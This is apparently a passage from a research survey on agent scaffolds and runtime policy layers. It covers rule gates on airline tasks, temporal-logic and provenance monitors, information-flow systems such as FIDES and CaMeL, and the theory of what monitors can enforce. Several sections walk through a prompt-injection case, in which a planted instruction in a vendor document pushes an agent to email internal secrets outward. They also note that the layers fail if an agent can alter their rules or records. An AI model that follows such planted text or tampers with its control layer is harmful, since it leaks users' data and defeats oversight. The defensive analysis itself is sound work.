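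The blueprint plausibly helps, since a program that removes used restaurants from the list of options cannot pick one twice, but how much it helps is uncertain. Qiu and colleagues found more modest gains in smaller tests. The blueprint completed 97.0% of 134 simulated household tasks, compared with 91.0% for ReAct. It solved 17 of 30 simulated science tasks, compared with 13 for ReAct. Both failed on plant growth and genetics, where the agent has to discover something that no procedure written in advance could contain.

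### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

Researchers call the code around a model a scaffold or harness. Many scaffolds add planning, memory or review but impose few hard rules, so comparing them mostly tests how much those additions help.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered predictions and tested three scaffolds with five models. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was plain ReAct. The second had the model write a full plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. The third had the same model act as planner, actor and reviewer. Each model was to attempt each of 139 questions three times with each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

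On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ReAct the worst for both. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, most of which used the two structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

ReAct also had a different web tool, a browser instead of a search function, so part of its deficit may be unrelated to planning. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning mode, and a separate planning step may help more when a model can't reason at length before it acts.

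Scaffolds made less difference in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The paper compares scaffolds by time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do tasks that an agent completes half the time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, has more elaborate prompts than ReAct. With Claude Opus 4.5, it had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of resampled datasets, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in 14.5% of them.

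Triframe is more complicated than ReAct. Before each action, it prompts the model for advice, generates several candidate actions and has the model rate them. In preliminary measurements, METR found that GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. By contrast, Starace found that the three-role scaffold helped the Claude models on the harder questions but not the models from Google and OpenAI. The scaffolds, tasks and model versions all differed, so neither study supports a general rule about which company's models benefit from added structure.

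In programming, the scaffold often affects token use more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. It also found up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task.

Scaffolds with similar average scores can solve different problems. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds around GPT-4o on 300 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. *ReCreate* treats the 37 issues that only the other scaffolds solved as recoverable by a better scaffold. Running the best scaffold again would probably also solve some of them, because a model's results vary between attempts.

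Extra computation can explain other gains too. A scaffold that plans, acts and reviews makes more model calls than a plain loop, which might do as well with the same resources. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) cites a study by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent matched or beat several multi-agent designs when all had the same budget of reasoning tokens. Extra computation doesn't account for all of Starace's results, since the structured scaffolds made fewer tool calls, and the plan-first scaffold with Gemini 3.1 Pro was the cheapest combination and the most accurate on the harder questions.

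### Do stronger models need less structure?

Many developers believe that structure helps weak models and hinders strong ones. Results on SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software issues, seem to support this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds that range from 33.6% to 53.6%, a spread of 20 points. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of 4.4 points. But the Opus results cover fewer scaffolds and combine two models. The lowest score is from Opus 4, so even this small gap may be partly due to the model.

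*Harness Engineering* (2026) proposes that success rises with a scaffold's complexity and then levels off. Its main example is mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold that solves about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The proposal remains a hypothesis, since testing it would require measuring complexity and comparing a series of scaffolds that use the same model on the same tasks.

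*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research work, offers more direct support for the idea that elaborate scaffolds can hold a strong model back. With Claude Opus 4.7, a minimal scaffold scored higher than two with more features, Hermes Agent (64.6%) and Claude Code (62.2%). The benchmarks offer less support for the idea that extra features help weaker models, because the weaker MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every scaffold.

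On the harder questions, Opus gained more from structure than the smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, had the largest gap between scaffolds, at 23 points. The benefit of structure may therefore depend as much on task difficulty as on model strength, because a plan adds little when the model already finds the task easy.

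The TravelPlanner results don't show a clear decline either. Qiu and colleagues report that the blueprint beat its best rival by 18.5 points with GPT-5.2, 17.6 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These leads are hard to compare because the rivals differ. ATLAS did very well with Gemini, and there is no ATLAS result for GPT-5.2. The smaller lead with Gemini may therefore not mean that a strong model benefits less from the blueprint. Against plain ReAct, the blueprint's lead was about 20 points with GPT-5.2 and Gemini and 25 with Claude. The doubts about which tasks each system ran on apply here too.

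It is also hard to decide which model is stronger. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of frontier models reversed between harnesses. Starace cites another, by Ndzomga, in which rankings stayed stable across 33 scaffolds. If rankings do change with the scaffold, part of a model's apparent strength comes from how well it fits the scaffold used to measure it.

Some structure supports the model, such as external memory, a separate plan or a second opinion on a proposed step, while other structure restricts its options. The supporting kind should matter less once a model can keep track of a task and plan by itself, and it can even do harm. METR describes a run in which Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it instead of starting again.

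Some of this help may remain useful to strong models. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) examines programs that call a model repeatedly, store the results and use them to choose the next query, for example to backtrack from a dead end. A model may be able to carry out each step of such a search but not represent the whole computation. In that case, training a model of the same size to imitate the search would not be enough to replace it.

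Rules that remove options have a different effect, which depends on whether the forbidden steps were mistakes. Lwin and Kumar's experiment comes closest to testing restriction alone, because the fixed order gave the model no new tools or information. All three models had fewer fully successful runs with the fixed order. The loss was largest for Grok Code Fast 1, which had the lowest success rate in both versions. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three models, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from the popular argument.

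*LLM-as-Code* (2026) makes a different argument for fixed control flow. Loops, branches and stopping conditions have to run exactly as written, and a system that samples its next step cannot guarantee that, however capable it is. The argument is right about guarantees, but it doesn't show that fixed control flow helps an agent solve more tasks. A capable model may make few such errors, and its freedom to depart from the procedure may help it solve more tasks than those errors cause it to fail.

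Most systems both help the agent and restrict it, so it is hard to tell which causes their results. The TravelPlanner blueprint, for example, keeps a list of used restaurants, which is a form of memory, and filters them out, which is a prohibition. In the test that added rules to the prompt, the competing methods had neither. Kim separates the effects better by removing memory and control one at a time, although removing memory also weakens control, which needs memory to recognise duplicates.

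The Java blueprint that Qiu and colleagues put into production has a simpler restriction, which blocks memory snapshots until the machine has stopped serving customers. They report about six incidents a quarter before the rule and none afterwards, but they had no comparison group. A stronger model might make this mistake less often, but the rule would hardly hinder it, because it could take the machine out of service and then continue. By contrast, the fixed order in the COBOL experiment also ruled out extra retries, some of which would probably have led to working programs.

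## How does a rule decide whether an action may run?

A rule does little harm if it blocks only mistakes, and whether it does depends on the information it uses. A rule that checks only the proposed call and an airline's database can stop an ineligible cancellation, but it cannot tell whether an outgoing email repeats something from a secret file. Rules that use more information can draw finer distinctions, but they depend on more of the agent's records being correct.

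### The proposed call and the current data

The gates that Reddy and colleagues built use the least information: the proposed call and the current contents of the database. A gate for the airline's cancellation rule could work like this:

```
if the tool is not "cancel reservation":    allow
look up the reservation in the database
if the customer has flown any part of it:   reject
if she booked it in the last 24 hours:      allow
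if the airline cancelled the flight:        allow
if the ticket is business class:            allow
if the customer has insurance:              allow
otherwise:                                  reject
```

For the customer with the ten-day-old economy ticket, the gate finds no flown segment and none of the four grounds for cancelling, so it rejects the call. The same inputs always give the same verdict, so an auditor who has the arguments and a copy of the record from the time of the call can repeat the check.

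The insurance line is looser than the policy, which counts insurance only if it covers the customer's reason for cancelling. The customer gives that reason in the conversation, and the database doesn't record it. Without access to the conversation, a gate must either allow every insured customer to cancel, which lets some forbidden cancellations through, or refuse them all, which blocks permitted ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a system called FORGE, whose airline rules also use the conversation. Code extracts the stated reason, and a rule then combines it with the reservation record. The verdict is still deterministic, but it can be wrong if the code extracts the wrong reason.

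Reddy and colleagues' suite has three other gates. One blocks any change in the number of passengers, another checks baggage changes against the free allowance, and the last blocks changes to a record that the agent has not read in the current session. Fare classes and booking times don't show what the agent has read, so the last gate also needs a history of the agent's calls. The suite stops at the first rejection and returns only the reason for it, so an agent whose call breaks two rules may need two attempts to find both faults.

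### What happened earlier

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write rules about the past in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Their rule for destructive actions is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)).

The box means "at every moment of the run", ∀a means "for every a", and the black diamond means "at some moment up to now". In words, every destructive action needs an earlier approval.

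One recorded run contains four calls: a database search, a read, a call to a tool named "confirm_for_deletion", and a deletion. A conversion program drops the search and the read, and labels the other two calls as an approval and a destructive action. MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules written as formulas, reports no violation because the approval comes before the deletion. In another run, the agent exports data without an approval in the log, and MonPoly reports a violation of the matching rule for exports.

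In this general version, *a* identifies the whole run, not the object being deleted, so one approval covers every later deletion. An agent permitted to remove a duplicate entry could then remove the other entries too. A stricter version ties the approval to the object. Neither version establishes that a person agreed to anything, because the "approval" in the example is one of the agent's own tool calls, which the conversion program recognises by name.

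Rules of this type can also include time limits. For example, consent might expire after 24 hours, or a device might accept only a set number of commands in six hours. According to Kekatos and colleagues, these formulas cannot express judgments about the meaning of free text, such as whether a message is harmful.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives a simpler rule about past actions, which forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send anything. The rule would prevent the program from sending out secrets it had read, but it would also prevent an office assistant from sending a lunch invitation after opening a spreadsheet.

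### What influenced the action

A provenance rule can be more selective because it depends on where the information behind an action came from. FORGE keeps a graph of events, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Developers write the rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research.

In FORGE's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The run has six relevant events:

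```
v1   the user asks for the summary
v2   the agent opens the vendor's document
v3   the file system returns it, planted text included
v4   the agent opens a secret internal file
v5   the file system returns the secret
v6   the agent proposes an email to an outside address
```

The policy consists of five rules, given here with "if" and "and" in place of Datalog's punctuation:

```
Tainted(e)     if   UntrustedInput(e)
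Tainted(e)     if   DependsOn(e, x) and Tainted(x)
HasSecret(e)   if   SensitiveInput(e)
HasSecret(e)   if   DependsOn(e, x) and HasSecret(x)
Deny(a)        if   ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)
```

Before the email goes out, FORGE supplies five facts: ExternalSend(v6), UntrustedInput(v3), SensitiveInput(v5), DependsOn(v6, v3) and DependsOn(v6, v5). The Datalog engine then derives the verdict:

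1. v3 is untrusted input, so Tainted(v3) holds.
2. v6 depends on v3, so Tainted(v6) holds.
3. v5 is sensitive input, so HasSecret(v5) holds.
4. v6 depends on v5, so HasSecret(v6) holds.
5. v6 is an external send with both properties, so Deny(v6) holds.

FORGE blocks the email and returns an explanation to the agent. If the agent had not opened the secret file, steps 3 to 5 would fail and this policy would not deny the email. Other policies can contain rules that derive Allow. A denial overrides any permission, and if the facts lead to neither, the operator's default applies. There is always a verdict, because Datalog evaluation terminates on any finite set of facts and has a unique result.

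FORGE cannot observe which parts of a prompt shaped the model's output, so it records a DependsOn relation between each output and every message in the prompt. Once this agent has read both files, the policy would also block an email to an outside address that said only that the report would be late. For a single agent with one growing prompt, the provenance rule therefore does little more than a rule that forbids outside email after the agent has read both an untrusted document and a secret one.

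The graph is more useful when a system has several agents. In a drug-safety system that queries a US Food and Drug Administration database, FORGE requires a supervisor's approval for each agent session. An approval given to another agent does not count, even if it came before the query, because the query does not depend on it in the required way.

Provenance rules can also apply to an action's individual arguments. For the AgentDojo tests, FORGE's designers wrote rules that check whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its destination came from an acceptable source. An action can pass these checks even if the agent has read untrusted text.

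### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and updates them as the data moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that uses two labels. The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

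FIDES enforces two basic rules. A call with serious consequences may run only if the choice of tool and its arguments come from trusted data. A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers. The second rule limits the damage a prompt injection can do, but does not prevent the injection.

The trust rule would stop most of an ordinary agent's useful work once the agent had read an email. The email is untrusted and enters the prompt, so everything the model proposes afterwards is untrusted too. FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text in memory, outside the prompt, and giving the model only a variable name. If the user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague on Slack, the model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the variable, and FIDES inserts the text just before the call runs. The rule for this tool requires a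 trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. An instruction planted in an email therefore reaches the colleague but not the model that chooses the tools.

If the user wants a summary instead, a second model with no tools reads the emails and stores its summary in another variable. An attacker could still corrupt the summary, for example by making it empty.

In some tasks, the agent's next step depends on an email's contents. For example, it may have to create a calendar event if somebody has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. The policy may then let the agent act on the answer, since the email can contribute only one bit to the decision. An attacker can still control that bit by sending a false request, and the event's details also come from the email. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers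 out of the version they tested on AgentDojo because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any untrusted data arrives. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes the plan from the user's request, a second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted data, and an interpreter checks the policy before each tool call. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, explain that the plan is a program in restricted Python, each value is labelled with its origin and permitted uses, and each tool has its own policy function. The plan resembles Qiu and colleagues' blueprint, except that a model writes it for each request. Planted text might change an address that the program uses, but the policy can reject the new address because of its origin. Tallam and Miller point out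 that CaMeL trusts the user's own request, which may be a mistake if an attacker has persuaded the user to paste something in.

These designs have the most difficulty when the user wants untrusted data to direct the agent. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. Under FIDES, reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted, and the policy then forbids the payment. Costa and colleagues describe most such failures as intended. By their classification, the right steps depend on what the agent reads in 43.8% of the banking tasks, 42.9% of the Slack tasks, 10.0% of the travel tasks and 5.0% of the office tasks.

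### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider worked out in 2000 which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and stops it before a violation. Such a monitor knows what has happened in the current run, but not what will happen later or what would have happened in another run. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, policies under which some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, if a run σ violates a safety property P, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ that no continuation τ can repair:

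not P(σ) ⇒ there is a σ′ such that not P(τ) for every τ that begins with σ′.

The rule that deletions need prior approval is a safety property, because a later approval cannot undo an unapproved deletion. Basin (2012) also classes history-based access rules as safety properties. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an agent that has not answered yet might still do so. A monitor could enforce a substitute, such as allowing at most ten tool calls before the agent must reply.

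Information flow is outside the class for a different reason. Suppose a program reads a salary and then fetches a public web page only if the salary is above a certain amount. The request contains no secret data, but the page's owner can learn something about the salary from its arrival. To detect the leak, a monitor would have to know what the program would have done with a different salary. Schneider notes that monitors can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter policy, such as forbidding all outside requests after the program reads a salary.

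Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive for agents. FIDES guarantees a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the confidential data.

A monitor can also enforce a policy in a way that makes the program useless. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, therefore use two standards. A monitor is sound if every run it lets through obeys the policy. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeyed the policy. If a program attempts a run σ and the monitor turns it into τ, the two requirements are

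P(τ), and if P(σ) then σ ≅ τ,

where ≅ means "equivalent in effect". A monitor that blocks everything is sound, provided that doing nothing is allowed, but it is not transparent. A false block makes a monitor less than transparent.

Transparency is judged against the written policy. When FIDES blocks the bill payment, the user's bill stays unpaid, but FIDES does not violate transparency, because its policy forbids the payment.

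Ligatti and colleagues also show that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can hold actions back and release them later. Suppose a policy requires a payment with every booking. The monitor could report a booking as accepted but hold it until the agent submits the payment, then carry out both. This doesn't work for every action. If the monitor holds back an email, the agent can't get a reply to it, and once the email has been sent, the monitor can't recall it.

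### Restricting an agent without making it stuck

Transparency protects runs that already obey the policy, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent can finish its task after a rule blocks an action. Control theory has a formal condition for being able to finish. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a system by the set L of event sequences it can produce and the subset Lm of sequences that complete a task. The system is nonblocking if every sequence in L can be extended to one in Lm.

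Their example is a machine that can be idle, working or broken down. Once it starts work, it either finishes and becomes idle, or breaks down and becomes idle after a repair. The machine is nonblocking because it can always return to idle, the state in which a task counts as complete. If a rule prohibited repairs, the machine would stay broken after its first breakdown.

For the airline's agent, the completed tasks could include a permitted cancellation, a correct refusal and a handover to a human. Rules that are reasonable separately can together prevent an agent from completing a task. One rule might require a manager's approval for a refund, and another might forbid the agent from contacting anyone but the customer during a conversation. The agent could then never complete a refund. Schneider observes that monitors used together enforce all their policies at once. Adding a rule therefore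 cannot weaken the protection, but it can block the only remaining way to complete a task.

Control theorists also look for the least restrictive controller, or supervisor. Ziller and Cury describe the solution as the "supremal controllable sublanguage" of the desired behaviour. A sublanguage is a set of permitted event sequences. It is controllable if no event beyond the supervisor's control, such as a breakdown or a customer's message, can lead outside the set. Wonham, Cai and Rudie explain "supremal" as uniquely maximal, so this set contains all the other controllable ones. A supervisor that permits exactly these sequences is maximally permissive. It forbids a step only when the step could lead to a violation that the supervisor could not prevent later.

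A control layer that was both maximally permissive and nonblocking would avoid unnecessary loss of capability, because the agent would keep every sequence of steps that the policy can safely allow and would always have some way to finish. However, the model might still fail to find a permitted way to finish. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent kept running into the same rejection instead of finding a permitted plan, and it failed all five runs.

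Designing such a supervisor also requires a model of everything the system can do. The basic calculations take polynomial time in the number of states, but Ramadge and Wonham warn that this number can grow exponentially with the number of the system's parts.

### Where gains and losses come from

If the model produces the same outputs with and without a gate until the gate first blocks a call, then a run in which the gate blocks nothing is identical to the same run without a gate. Any effect on task success must therefore come from runs in which the gate blocks at least one call.

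For each kind of first block i, let pᵢ be its share of all runs, sᵢ the success rate if the call had gone through, and rᵢ the success rate after the block. The change in task success is

Δ = Σ pᵢ (rᵢ − sᵢ).

With invented figures for 100 runs, the calculation might look like this:

| First block in the run | Runs | Successes without the gate | Successes with the gate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
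| None | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Stops a violation | 30 | 0 | 12 | +12 |
| Stops a permitted and needed call | 5 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Enforces a rule against a step the task needs | 5 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 54 | +6 |

Gains come from runs that would have broken the policy but recover after the block. On a benchmark that compares final databases, most of these runs would have failed anyway, so a block does little to lower the score even if the agent doesn't recover. The agent recovers most easily when it should refuse the request, because the block leaves the reservation as it should be and the agent only has to avoid making another mistake. The rejection message may also help, but Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate its effect from that of the block.

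A false block makes the agent fail the task unless it finds another way to do it, which a better model may do more often. If the policy itself forbids a step that the task needs, even a better model has no permitted way to succeed unless the policy or the design changes.

Reddy and colleagues use a shorter version of this formula, in which the total effect is roughly the share of cases where a gate fires multiplied by the average effect in those cases. In practice they have to compare groups of tasks, because runs without gates have no blocks to count. Success on tasks where no gate fires will still differ a little between runs with and without gates, because a model's results vary from run to run.

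The formula covers layers that affect a run only when they block a call. FIDES also changes what the model reads and how it must refer to data, so it can affect a run without blocking anything. With FIDES's policy checks switched off, GPT-4o completed 63.5% of the office tasks, compared with 75.0% for an ordinary agent. For systems like this, the formula needs an extra term for the effect of changes that are always present.

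### What the verdicts depend on

A control layer's guarantees depend on conditions that security engineers studied long before language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined the US Air Force's need to share computers among people with different security clearances. Anderson's panel worried that a hostile user could bypass or suspend the security controls, and it warned against adding security to a finished system. Air Force research in this period produced the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks every access, that other programs cannot tamper with, and that is simple enough for people to verify.

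Every relevant action must pass through the monitor. Schneider's rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way the program can send one. This requirement is easier to meet for agents, because the model can act only through the program around it. It is harder to meet if a tool runs arbitrary code, since one permitted call can then contain many actions. FORGE covers only the tool calls and network libraries that its designers connected to it. The tested versions of FORGE and FIDES also did not check the agent's final reply, so a false or manipulated answer could still reach the user.

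The recorded facts must be true and complete. Kekatos and colleagues had to correct one of their search patterns for approvals, "ack", because it also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. Datalog treats a fact as false if it is absent from the records and does not follow from the rules, so a lost approval record causes a false block under the rule "deny unless approved", while a missing label on an untrusted document lets the email through under the rule "deny if tainted".

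The policy must also express what its writers intended. FORGE enforces the rules it receives, so it permits a harmful action if the rules do. Finally, the agent must not be able to change the layer's code, rules or stored records.

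## When do rules raise task success?

How often a block turns a failing run into a successful one depends on the model, the tools and what the benchmark scores. Reddy and colleagues measured this in the most detail, using their four airline gates.

### Four gates on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues ran the agent on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old, and used GPT-4.1 to play the customer. They ran each of the 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without them, using the same code. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database was left in a wrong state but no tool returned an error, so an operator would not have known which runs to retry.

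With the gates, successful runs rose from 74 of 250 (29.6%) to 105 of 250 (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 points (95% interval 4.0 to 21.2). A second experiment with 15 new random seeds per task gave almost the same result, a rise from 30.8% to 43.1% over 750 runs per condition, so lucky seeds are an unlikely explanation. The interval for the second gain, 4.1 to 21.3, is no narrower despite the extra runs, because much of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks. The gates may still happen to suit these tasks.

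The agent also became more consistent, with its pass^5 rising from 8.0% to 26.0%. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation the policy forbids. With the gates, the agent passed this task in all 16 runs across several settings of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1. No setup without gates passed it more than once in 16 runs.

### How much of the gain comes from the gates

Reddy and colleagues divided the tasks according to whether a gate blocked anything in the five gated runs.

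| Tasks | Number | Success without gates | Success with gates | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one block | 26 | 18 of 130 (13.8%) | 43 of 130 (33.1%) | +19.2 |
| No blocks | 24 | 56 of 120 (46.7%) | 62 of 120 (51.7%) | +5.0 |

Weighting each change by its share of the tasks gives the overall gain:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4.

Only the 10.0 points can be attributed to the gates, because the gates blocked nothing on the other 24 tasks. The 5.0-point rise on those tasks could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −5.0 to 14.2 and includes zero. The interval for the tasks with blocks runs from 6.9 to 33.1.

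Sorting the tasks this way may also have contributed. A task counts as having no blocks if the agent happened to propose nothing forbidden in five gated runs, but it may have broken a rule in the ungated runs of the same task. This makes the gated runs look better on those 24 tasks and worse on the other 26. The 10.0 is therefore rough, but the total of 12.4 does not depend on the sorting.

Reddy and colleagues also audited each gate by comparing the calls it blocked with the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution also avoided the call. The audit included a fifth gate, on basic economy tickets, that they left out of the main suite.

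| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, although its verdicts were as deterministic as the cancellation gate's. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the 12.4-point gain in success. It blocked the most calls, made no errors, and is the only gate whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, far less than their conclusion implies. Removing the passenger gate, which also made no errors, raised success by 4 points. Success moved by 5 points on tasks where no gate acted, so differences of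 this size may be noise. The audit is good evidence of which gates block the right calls, but weaker evidence of how much each gate adds to success.

With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the same four gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues did not replicate this result, and the interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Success rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks with blocks and fell from 76.9% to 74.4% on the other 32.

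Gates blocked GPT-5.2 in 43 of 250 runs and GPT-4o mini in 83. On the tasks with blocks, GPT-5.2 gained 30 successes and GPT-4o mini gained 25, or about 0.7 and 0.3 extra successes per blocked run. This suggests that the stronger model broke the rules less often and recovered better when a gate stopped it. However, GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks where gates blocked calls, and Reddy and colleagues warn that gates chosen with one model may block another too often.

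### Where gates have something to correct

Many of the retail tools in τ²-bench already refuse forbidden changes, so a gate that repeats their checks can only add errors. This makes the retail domain a useful control. Reddy and colleagues ran a set of retail gates on eight tasks, and success fell from 40 of 64 runs (62.5%) to 37 (57.8%). The interval for this 4.7-point drop includes zero. They attribute most of the drop to a bug that made a gate block corrected retries that the tool would have accepted.

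They also tried a simple gate on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of multi-step tool use. The gate blocked nothing in 200 cases. The success rate was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. Most failures involved calls in the wrong order or mistakes about the current state, and bad calls usually returned an error.

Reddy and colleagues set out five conditions that a benchmark must meet to test gates of this kind, and both controls fail the second:

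- The agent acts through structured calls that code can read.
- The tools carry out forbidden changes without an error.
- Code can decide the rule from the call and the current data.
- The benchmark checks the final state.
- The tasks lead the agent to break the rule.

The last condition is easy to overlook. WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, nearly meets the others once a policy is added. But its simulated requests are cooperative, and only one of five rules that Reddy and colleagues tried there was ever triggered. By contrast, on eight airline tasks chosen for their violations, the gates raised success by 30.0 points instead of 12.4. An airline that rarely receives requests for forbidden cancellations should expect a smaller gain than the benchmark shows.

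Code can decide more rules than the four gates cover. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, judged that code could enforce 42 of the 51 airline requirements they considered in scope. *PolicyGuard* is less encouraging, finding that 29 of 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. The two counts are compatible because code can record earlier calls and replace a loosely worded "yes" with a fixed confirmation step, although a gate that has access only to the current call can do neither.

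### Stronger models and fuller policies

FORGE checks calls against several dozen Datalog rules in each domain. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports its effect on three stronger models, with four runs of each task. Claude Opus 4.5 played the simulated customer and, in both conditions, had extra instructions not to leave before the agent had finished, so the scores are not comparable with public ones.

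| Agent | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^4 | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 72.0% | 88.4% → 89.0% | 77.2% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 34.0% → 62.0% | 82.9% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% → 81.0% | 76.0% → 68.0% | 87.5% → 87.3% | 74.6% → 77.2% |
| Average | 74.7% → 81.5% | 58.0% → 67.3% | 86.3% → 87.4% | 71.9% → 74.6% |

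The airline result for GPT-5.2 partly makes up for the lack of a replication by Reddy and colleagues. A different team, using different rules and a different simulated customer, found a similar starting success rate (63.0% against 61.2%) and a somewhat larger gain (14.5 points against 10.4). The two sets of rules do overlap, since 42 of the 93 airline calls that FORGE blocked were ineligible cancellations.

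The gain again comes from tasks where FORGE blocked a call. Three models and 50 airline tasks make 150 model-task pairs, and FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of them. Average success in those 33 pairs rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while in the other 117 it stayed at 84.8%. Agents usually recovered after a block, succeeding in 52 of the 68 airline runs and 108 of the 131 retail runs in which FORGE blocked a call.

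The rules probably didn't cause Gemini's decline on the airline tasks. FORGE blocked Gemini on two of the 50 tasks, and success on those two rose from 12.5% to 37.5%. On the 48 tasks where FORGE blocked nothing, success fell from 85.4% to 82.8% and pass^4 from 79.2% to 70.8%. The most likely cause is chance, which means that pass^4 on 50 tasks can move by 8 points for reasons unrelated to the rules. Chance may also explain part of GPT-5.2's 28-point rise in pass^4. That rise amounts to 14 tasks, and FORGE blocked nothing on four of them.

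The small retail gain fits the control experiment, because the retail tools already prevent many errors. Some of the remaining errors don't affect the score. In the retail runs without FORGE, agents made 32 product lookups before verifying the customer's identity. These lookups occurred in 17 runs, 13 of which still received full marks. Blocking such lookups improves compliance without raising measured success.

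Hong and colleagues put checks around the tools for all the airline requirements they judged enforceable. They used a cleaned-up version of the 50 tasks and measured success at the first attempt. GPT-4o went from 36% to 48% and GPT-5 from 68% to 70%, and neither change is statistically significant. Without the checks, GPT-4o broke an enforceable rule in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%, with another 10% of GPT-5's runs unclear. GPT-5 may have gained less because it broke fewer rules, which left less for the checks to correct. But one attempt at each of 50 tasks is too little data to distinguish a gain of 2 points from one of 10.

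Their results in other domains are clearer. On 100 tasks for an in-car voice assistant, the checks raised GPT-5's success from 59% to 72%, a significant difference. The benchmark also scores how well the agent follows the policy, partly using a language model as judge, and that score rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

### A rule that left success unchanged

FORGE's drug-safety test shows that a rule can greatly improve compliance without changing task success. A group of GPT-4.1 agents answered three questions about drugs, such as whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. They took their evidence from the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels, and each agent session needed approval to query the labels.

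Without FORGE, the agents answered correctly in all 15 runs, five for each question, but followed the approval rule in none of them. They made 40 unauthorised requests in total. With FORGE, they answered correctly and followed the rule in all 15 runs. FORGE blocked 40 requests, and each time the agent obtained approval and tried again.

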